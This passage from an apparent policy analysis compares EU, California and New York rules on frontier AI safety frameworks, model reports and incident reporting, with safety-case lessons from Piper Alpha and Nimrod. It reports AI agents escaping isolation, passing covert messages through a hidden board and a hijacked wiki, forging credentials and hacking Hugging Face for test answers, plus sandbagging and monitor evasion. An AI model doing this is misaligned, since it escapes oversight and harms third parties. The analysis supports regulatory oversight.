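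An official checking compliance would need the test logs, the date of the decision, the training records and the committee's confirmation. If training continued on the sixth day without a decision, the company would be in breach, regardless of what anyone there thought about the model.

Drafters first choose between a numeric and a descriptive trigger. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The great merit of a numeric trigger is that anyone can easily spot an apparent breach like this. xAI answered that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding, so a framework also needs to specify which models its threshold covers. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time. That may reflect real improvement,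 or it may show that a company can train a model just far enough to pass a known test.

A descriptive trigger can catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but somebody has to decide whether the description fits. The rewritten clause uses both kinds, and on the reported facts the break-in at Hugging Face would have set off the second. The drawback is that a fairly weak model might find an obscure flaw by chance and force the company to stop work for a week. A developer could reasonably accept a few false alarms to have a rule that it cannot argue its way out of.

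The other choices are who decides, the deadline, and the consequence. The chief risk officer in the example is independent of research and products, as the Code recommends. The deadline keeps a review from continuing past the decision to release the model, and the default keeps the company from benefiting from delay. OpenAI's wording lets development resume once the company has "specified" the safeguards, while the rewritten clause requires them to be working.

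Publishing the 20 test systems would make it easy to train a model specifically for them, or to avoid them. In California and New York, the developer could redact the annex that lists them, but the AI Office would see the whole text if the developer had signed the Code. A signatory would also need to build in a safety margin, for example by setting the trigger at three systems if it believed the real danger began at five.

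### The incentive to promise less

A company's lawyer might advise against publishing the rewritten clause, because under state law a precise promise can only create liability when a vague one on the same topic may satisfy the statute. Johnston described SB 53 as requiring companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that this incentive matters. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, calls it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which it does not treat as its legal framework, and dropped the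 most important of them in February 2026. It attributed that change to competition, so the law may have had little to do with it. But it is hard to see why a company would write a second, weaker document for the law if it were content to be bound by the first.

Strict promises can also distort judgments about whether a model has reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. A clause that stops all work at a threshold still gives everyone in the company a reason to hope the test comes out just below it, which is another argument for taking the decision away from the people who build the model.

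Putting the detailed promises in a separate document may protect a company less than it hopes. Both states define a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them, so an Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy is a framework too. The ban on false statements also covers a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. No court has yet ruled on either point.

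Defenders of these laws have three replies to the wider problem. One is that the laws set minimum content. A framework that omits one of the ten topics is not a "compliant document", and the developer can be penalised for publishing it. A company therefore has to address weight security, for example, but it can still write very little about it. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should help somewhat, and the Code's measurable tiers help more. Illinois has gone further on outside evaluation. Its recently approved SB 315 makes this compulsory, according to CSIS, while California and New York leave it optional.

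Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, has argued that SB 53's open-endedness is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He is probably right when it comes to choosing tests. But a legislature could require every threshold to have a named decision-maker, a deadline and a consequence without knowing how to test a model for cyber skills.

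Another reply is that companies can be compared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI beside the Code's measures. It also has columns for three Chinese developers but lists no frameworks for them. A reader can read across a row to see which company has written least, much as a bank examiner compares several banks' responses to the same request. The comparison works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. It could even lead careful companies to promise less, if their lawyers notice how little their competitors have promised.

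The strongest reply is that a regulator can ask for more, though so far mainly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts DIGIT's broad power to make rules with California's law, which gives the agency in charge no such power. DIGIT could, for instance, require developers to state who decides that a model has crossed a threshold and to report each decision. Its power to dictate the safeguards themselves is less clear. Spangler reports that Governor Hochul said in September the state could also require measures such as a "kill switch", but the extra requirements that the act expressly mentions concern reporting and publication. A rule requiring a shutdown mechanism would have to rest on DIGIT's general power to implement the act, and a developer would have a good argument that the legislature had left that duty out.

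## Reporting on models before release and during internal use

A safety framework sets out how a developer will treat any model it builds. Once a model exists, the developer also has to report what it can do, what the tests found and why the company went ahead with release or internal use. A large developer that sells a model in Europe, California and New York, and lets its staff use it, will have to keep four documents up to date.

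### Four documents

| Document | Reader | Due | What the developer may leave out | How long it must keep the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Nothing that Annex XI lists, though the detail may vary with the model's size and risk | 10 years after the model goes on the market, under the Code of Practice |
| Model report | AI Office | By the day the model goes on the EU market | Only what national security law forbids it to share | 10 years for the test and safeguard records behind the report |
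| Transparency report | The public | By the day of deployment | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger security or public safety | Five years for whatever it redacted |
| Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT in New York | Every three months, or on another schedule | The acts set no minimum content | The acts set no period |

The technical documentation is an engineering record. *Annex XI* of the AI Act requires the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data and how the developer cleaned it, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the developer also describes its evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing. The annex does not require a judgment on whether the model is safe enough. Officials would mainly use the documentation to check other documents,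 since its compute figure should match the one in the developer's notification. Article 53, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also lets the Commission adopt rules on how to measure compute and energy, which could settle some disputes over those figures.

The model report comes from the Code of Practice, so only companies that signed the Code's safety chapter must submit one in this form. The chapter's official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also include every test result relevant to those risks, the limits of its safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how it expects to develop the model over the next six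 months. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim version containing the justification. The AI Office does not approve the report, so a model can go on sale the same day officials first read about it.

The signatory must also update a model report when something seriously undermines the justification, such as an incident involving a similar model, a better testing method, or new tools that let the model do more. If the signatory changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must give the AI Office a new report at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed or that it is about to replace.

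Developers must disclose much less in the transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish seven items, none of which concerns danger: its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers may put all of this in a system card, the long technical report that leading companies already publish with a new model. Neither state specifies how detailed a summary must be, so a few sentences might satisfy the wording. The ban on materially false or misleading statements probably constrains a large developer more than the list of required contents does.

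### A model report for an invented model

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, wants to sell Heron, a model that writes and runs software. Larkfield's framework uses the numeric cyber threshold from the rewritten clause discussed earlier, so Heron reaches the critical level if it takes control of at least 3 of 20 test systems. The table summarizes the cyber part of Larkfield's report on Heron. All figures are illustrative.

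| Part of the report | What Larkfield tells the AI Office | What a public version could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Works on software for up to eight hours without help. Some 900 staff have used it since 1 March, partly to write training code | Which parts of the training process it works on |
| Tests and effort | Ten attempts on each of 20 systems, safeguards off, $200 of computing per attempt. A second round at $2,000. One outside tester had four weeks | The identity of the test systems and the instructions that worked best |
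| Result against the threshold | One system at $200, two at $2,000. The threshold is three | Very little, if readers are to judge the result |
| Safeguards | A filter stopped 996 of 1,000 hostile requests. Only vetted companies get access | How the filter recognises an attack |
| Remaining risk | A patient attacker will get some requests past the filter. The test systems had no human defenders, but real targets may be older and weaker | Known ways around the filter |
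| Decision | The chief risk officer approved the release. The approval lapses if anyone gets Heron to take a third system | Names of junior staff |

An official needs the figures for effort to judge how much the result is worth. Heron took over a second system when Larkfield spent ten times as much, so the official should ask what it would do at $20,000 an attempt, which a criminal gang could afford. It might still take over only two. Without that test, the finding "below the threshold" applies only at the amount Larkfield chose to spend. The Code therefore requires the report to explain how the developer drew out the model's full abilities, and to compare the risk from the model at its full abilities with the risk once safeguards are in place.

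The filter's success rate is 99.6%. If an attacker sends 500 differently worded requests, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. Larkfield could reply that it would close the attacker's account after the tenth attempt, which is a good answer if the report includes evidence that it closes accounts at that point.

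A table of results can also hide choices about scoring. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous test task, and the refusal does not show whether it could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted such refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which risks overstating what the model can do. She finds the choice defensible but objects that the system card presents it like any other technical detail. If Larkfield had counted refusals as failures, its model might have looked weaker and safer on the same transcripts.

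To help officials check the scoring, the Code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a tenth of Heron's 200 attempts had gone wrong, for example because a software fault made the model stop early, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five samples showed the problem. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any result close to a threshold.

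If Larkfield releases Heron in all three places on 1 June 2027, the transparency report and the model report are both due by that day. If the AI Office agrees, Larkfield can submit the full model report as late as 22 June. The next model report is due by 1 December unless an exception applies. Larkfield must keep its detailed test records until at least June 2037. It must keep anything it cut from the transparency report for five years, until about June 2032. The state acts do not say when the five years begin, but the natural reading is the date of publication.

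### What stays out of public view

The five-year rule in the two states covers only information that the developer removed from a published document. It does not cover raw test results that never went into a draft, or the assessments behind an internal-use summary. An Attorney General who opened a case in 2029 might find the unredacted report but not the transcripts that would show whether it was accurate. The Code is better because, besides its 10-year rule, it has signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk management so they can show them to the AI Office, and keep incident records for at least five years.

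Public-records laws let anyone ask a US state agency for the documents it holds. California clearly exempts the internal-use summaries. New York meant to do the same but seems to have made a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The reference would make sense in California's law, where the same duty is in the transparency section. A newspaper could argue that New York's exemption doesn't cover the summaries. A court would probably interpret the exemption as covering them despite the mistake, and the state's general exemption for trade secrets would protect some of the contents anyway, but DIGIT would do well to get the error corrected.

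The Code calls for a published summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory makes the initial judgement about whether it is necessary. European readers may therefore learn most about a model from the report its developer publishes under California law.

### China's filing before launch

China's main check comes before public launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company applies through the regulator's provincial office, officials test the service themselves, and the company waits for the filing to be accepted before launching. This is close to licensing, although the Chinese term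 means something more like registration.

The assessment concentrates on the model's answers. Under a technical standard first published in 2024, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the model is tested on a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", which covers political dissent. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

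A Chinese official can fail a model on these numbers before anyone uses it, while officials in the EU, California and New York cannot. But a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass, and the measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Officials therefore learn little from the filing about a powerful model that stays in-house. An EU model report would come closer to describing the danger of such a model, though the duty to write one depends on when the AI Act begins to apply, which is disputed.

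### Why internal use matters

Companies usually have their best models for some time before customers do, and staff may run them with fewer restrictions. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) uses the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the model's skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. OpenAI had not deployed the model, so a transparency report would not have covered it.

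Staff also use these models to build the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model with the wrong goals, or one an intruder had tampered with, could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code, or corrupt the training data of its successors. A customer's chatbot rarely has access to such research, code or data. An insider could also misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about.

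The California Assembly recorded that amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Developers still submit the confidential summary through a secure portal, which also accepts incident reports and is described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Both acts require developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Taken literally, this means a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. But its framework must explain how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that framework, so it would eventually breach another duty if it kept reporting nothing. It could still assess rarely and write short summaries. The two states differ on timing. California lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office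 in writing, while in New York DIGIT has to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine advise large developers to consider seeking such an agreement so that they can report less often. In return, DIGIT could reasonably ask for, say, an immediate report when a much more capable model goes into internal use.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues expect California to need a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could suddenly speed up progress. The early signs would appear inside the companies, so a state official would have the best chance of reading about them in the internal-use summary. Checking is the weak part because the Office of Emergency Services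 cannot demand the assessment behind a summary.

### What the summaries should contain

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because neither the state laws nor the Code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A model that is also sold to the public counts if staff use it for these tasks. This is sensible because the danger comes from what the model has access to.

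They suggest questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and pick out four as offering the most benefit for the least burden:

- What concerning behaviour does the company watch for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones in areas such as hacking?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

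The last question is the most useful to an official because the answer is a number that can be tracked over time. If Larkfield reported 95% in March and 40% in September, the official would know that humans understood less of how the company was building its models, even if the results of every safety test were still good. The number would need a definition of review that excludes cursory approvals, such as an expert approving 300 changes in an afternoon.

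The short list leaves out how long the models work without a human steering them, a question from the longer list that it should include. The dispute over OpenAI's framework was about this ability. The longer list also covers the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models, which would show how fast the company is automating its research. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about this figure because publishing it could reveal strategy and push competitors to speed up. They would give it to regulators or trusted outsiders instead.

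They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but a company could start using a far more capable model the day after it files and say nothing for three months. Requiring a report when use changes fixes this, but relies on the company to notice the change and admit that it is significant. Combining the two is a good answer, although frequent triggers could tempt companies to rush their reports.

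Charnock and colleagues take seriously the objection that companies could examine themselves less closely if they had to report what they found. Confidential filing reduces the embarrassment, but a regulator may still object to what it reads. They are less persuasive when they argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could be used against them if their claims turned out to be false. Someone would first have to discover that the claims were false, and they concede that outsiders without access to the internal models will struggle to confirm what a report says.

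### Sharing summaries between states

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, so it would not have to build a secure channel from scratch, and he argues that this needs no new legislation. The act does let DIGIT send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, after considering factors such as continuing risks and the need to coordinate.

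Sharing reports would help states that lack a frontier AI law or staff who could negotiate with a developer. It would also let officials compare what a company told two states about the same model in the same quarter. Differences might be innocent, but they would be worth following up.

California could not fully reciprocate. Its act authorises officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but not internal-use summaries. They may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies.

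Confidentiality is the harder problem. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but a journalist could request one under the law of the state that receives it. The best-known platform of this kind, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, holds licensing records for mortgage lenders and other financial firms, and federal law protects the confidentiality of what financial regulators share through it. DIGIT might qualify for that protection, but California's Office of Emergency Services probably would not, because it does not regulate finance. A written agreement between the states could provide some protection, but an agency usually cannot exempt itself from its state's public-records law by contract. Each additional copy of a report on an unreleased model also increases the risk of theft.

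Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* points out that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards. In California and New York, this option covers incident reports but not internal-use summaries. Even if the federal government created a national incident reporting system, the states would still receive the summaries separately, and the question of sharing them would remain.

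### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to explain why a risk is acceptable, which test results alone do not do. It sets out an argument that critics can follow and challenge. None of the three frontier AI laws requires a safety case by name, though the justification in the EU's model report comes close.

Larkfield would start with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "Selling Heron to vetted companies, with the filter running, does not materially raise the risk of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion." This specifies the users, the safeguard and the harm, whereas "Heron is safe" would be too vague. Because the claim covers only vetted companies, Larkfield would need a new case if it later offered Heron to the public.

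Larkfield would then break the claim into steps. It might argue that Heron cannot take over well-defended systems often enough to cause damage on that scale, and that vetting and the filter keep Heron's lesser skills away from most attackers. Writing the steps down shows what each one assumes. The first assumes that the 20 test systems are at least as easy to attack as the real ones that matter.

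Each step needs its own evidence. The 200 attempts support the first step, and the 1,000 hostile requests support the second. Nothing in the report supports the assumption about the test systems, and the possibility listed in the remaining-risk entry, that real targets may be weaker, casts doubt on it. In an ordinary report, a reader could easily miss this gap because the surrounding pages are full of numbers.

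Finally, someone who did not write the case looks for flaws in it. They might ask whether Heron recognised that it was in a test and held back, or whether further training by a customer would remove its reluctance to attack. Larkfield should record each objection and what it did in response, including the objections it could not answer. Bank supervisors ask for the same kind of challenge to a bank's statistical models. The challenge works only if the critic has enough standing to delay the release.

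Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to connect safety cases to internal-use reports. A company would report whenever something invalidated its last published case. In a quarter when nothing did, it would need to say little more than that the case still held. This would save effort, but Charnock and colleagues want companies to report new privileged uses even when the old case seems to cover them.

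### Piper Alpha

Safety cases became widely known through the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, although Britain had required something similar of large chemical plants since 1984. On 6 July 1988, workers on the platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a temporary plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

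The night shift should have learned about the missing valve through the platform's permit system, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that people there did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited only weeks earlier and missed the problem. Cullen considered their inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety.

Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster recommended that each operator present a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Regulations followed in 1992, and supervision moved from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The operator had to make the argument because it knew the platform best, but it could not keep operating unless the regulator accepted the case. A frontier developer that sends a model report to the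 AI Office also makes its own argument, but it does not need the office to accept the report in order to keep operating.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

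Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the Nimrod accident, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet it presented the task as complete. QinetiQ's staff supported the work without reading the reports. The ministry's team gave the project to someone fairly junior and signed it off. Almost everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

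Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to discourage people from setting out to prove that a system was safe. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who ran the equipment.

### Signs of a hollow AI report

An official reading a model report can look for the same failures. Unfinished work is the easiest to spot. If six of Larkfield's 15 risk scenarios ended with "further evaluation planned" and the report still concluded that the overall risk was acceptable, the official should ask Larkfield what it based that conclusion on.

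If Larkfield pointed out that Heron 1 had been on sale for a year without causing harm, that would also be weak evidence about a new model that can do things Heron 1 could not. The Code lets signatories do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, provided they justify the comparison. A company could use this honestly for a small update. It could also misuse it over a long series of updates, until its newest model no longer resembles the one that was properly tested, even though each model resembles the one before it.

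An outside tester may be included mainly for show. QinetiQ's name on the Nimrod work reassured people who did not know how little it had checked. The Code calls for reports to state what access and resources the tester had, so an official can see if a respected organisation was given only three days and a heavily restricted model.

Judgements that look like measurements are harder to spot. Martino Lena again cites the GPT-6 Astra system card, which disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment. A hollow report would have given the monitoring score without mentioning that OpenAI had decided to accept it. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such choices, and that every company explain its choice at each point. That would make omissions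 easier to see, but companies could learn to fill in each heading with a stock paragraph, which is roughly what happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

Officials can also ask engineers who work on the model whether they recognise the argument, and ask the company what the report changed. If Larkfield's tests never led it to delay a release, add a safeguard or restrict a customer, its models may have been very safe, or nobody may have intended the tests to affect anything. The Code makes signatories list the conditions under which their justification would fail, which helps officials judge which explanation is right. Larkfield's approval lapses if anyone gets Heron to take a third test system, and an outsider with access to the model and the tests could try to do that. A condition such as "a fundamental change in the risk landscape" would let the company go on selling Heron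 whatever happened.

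## Reporting a serious incident on time

A model report describes what a developer expects its model to do. If the model then does something harmful, the developer may have to report the incident within a deadline that ranges from 24 hours to 15 days. The work has five steps:

1. Detect the event.
2. Decide, separately for each law, whether it meets the definition of a reportable incident.
3. Establish when the clock started, and record who knew what at that point.
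4. File a first report containing what the company knows so far.
5. Correct and complete the report as the investigation continues.

### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, so developers have to adapt it to models. The European Commission's draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk systems but expressly excludes general-purpose models.

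California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

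In either state, a developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

| Rule | Event | First report due | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer learns that its model was involved | AI Office |
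| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | DIGIT |
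| Both states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery | Police or another suitable authority |

The Code's deadlines bind only companies that signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that for everyone else, the Act requires a report "without undue delay". It also notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

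The rules on corrections also differ. A signatory must update an unresolved case every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In New York, a developer that learns more "may" submit an amended report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and California has the same rule. Because neither state requires a correction, an early mistake could stay on file.

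### The breach at Hugging Face

The best test of these rules so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. It also reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

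An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to open a security incident the next day. Engineers repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt it and were back on the internet. On 11 July, they got into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to their test. Over the following days, they obtained credentials and some private data.

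Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Was it reportable?

Whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident depends partly on whether the Act covers unreleased models, which is disputed. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased and the test was internal. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Recital 115 of the Act supports their view that it was reportable, since it calls for a report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. It also matters that GPT-5.6 Sol, which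 OpenAI had already released, took part. Its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The event must also involve a qualifying kind of harm. The Act's list does not include hacking, and OpenAI could have argued that the loss of some private data was not serious harm to property. But OpenAI signed the Code, which sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and it would have struggled to deny that taking control of another company's servers was serious. A company that had not signed, such as Meta, could more easily argue that the harm did not qualify.

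In California, deception is the only possible ground for requiring a report, because the incident caused no injury or catastrophe. The agents evaded the controls meant to isolate them and at one point forged administrator credentials, which the Attorney General could call a deceptive technique. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of a practice target, not of its own network. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would help show increased catastrophic risk. The company could reply that exploiting a software flaw deceives nobody and that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

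The official's case would be arguable but not strong. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project was more pessimistic when another OpenAI case came to light in September. He told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

New York's act was not yet in force, but its definition would raise the same argument about deception, with less time to settle it. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in either state because nobody's life was in danger.

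### When did the clock start?

The table gives the deadlines for three possible starting dates, assuming the events met each definition and New York's act was in force.

| Starting date | What someone at OpenAI knew | New York | EU Code, cyber breach | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were moving through the network in an unintended way | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | The outage was a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
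| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

20 July is the natural starting date for reporting the intrusion itself. OpenAI could not have reported the break-in before it happened, and it did not learn from Hugging Face's 16 July announcement that its own models were responsible.

The earlier dates matter if the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI was reportable on its own. A report filed by New York's deadline would have reached officials 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face. California's deadline would have fallen a day after the break-in. However, the staff who saw the warning signs did not run the response in July. New York's deadline runs from when "the developer" learns enough facts, and an official could argue that a company knows what its on-call engineers know. A developer can reduce this risk by sending every such alert to one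 person responsible for deciding whether to report it.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI appears to have told the EU promptly about the Hugging Face hack. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the news became public. OpenAI would therefore have done so by 21 July, one day after it made the connection. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company reported the hack to the AI Office. The date of the formal report is not public, so the first notice may have been less than a full filing. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission sent follow-up requests for information in October.

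OpenAI's record on two other cases is less clear. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that he would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Yet on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier's statement is better evidence than Euractiv's article on whether a report existed, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was on time without knowing its date.

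The other case concerned RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security matter and the wiki incident as misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, so misalignment that harms nobody has no obvious deadline. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), OpenAI said that AI companies "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", and it published its own framework in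 mid-September. OpenAI had a point about misalignment without harm, but a company that labels an event before checking the legal definition may miss a deadline that does apply.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed its first cases on 30 July. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs and found that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic chose what to publish, whereas a report under the Code would have had to cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the root cause and the corrective measures, and a report under California's rules would have had to explain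 why the event qualified. California probably could not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the lack of concealment makes deception hard to argue. None of the deadlines would have made Anthropic look sooner, because they start only when the developer discovers something.

### Early or accurate

OpenAI's public statements show what an early report can get wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, which matters to whether EU law applies. The update also said that agents had used four accounts on other services. The first statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warning signs in May and June, which appeared in the August account. An official who had read only the first statement would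 have overestimated OpenAI's monitoring.

Even so, the July statement was useful. It identified the models involved and disclosed that OpenAI had told the supplier about the software flaw the agents used. Other companies may still have been exposed to that flaw at the time. OpenAI published the statement about a day after linking its agents to the break-in, which suggests that 72 hours is long enough for a first report.

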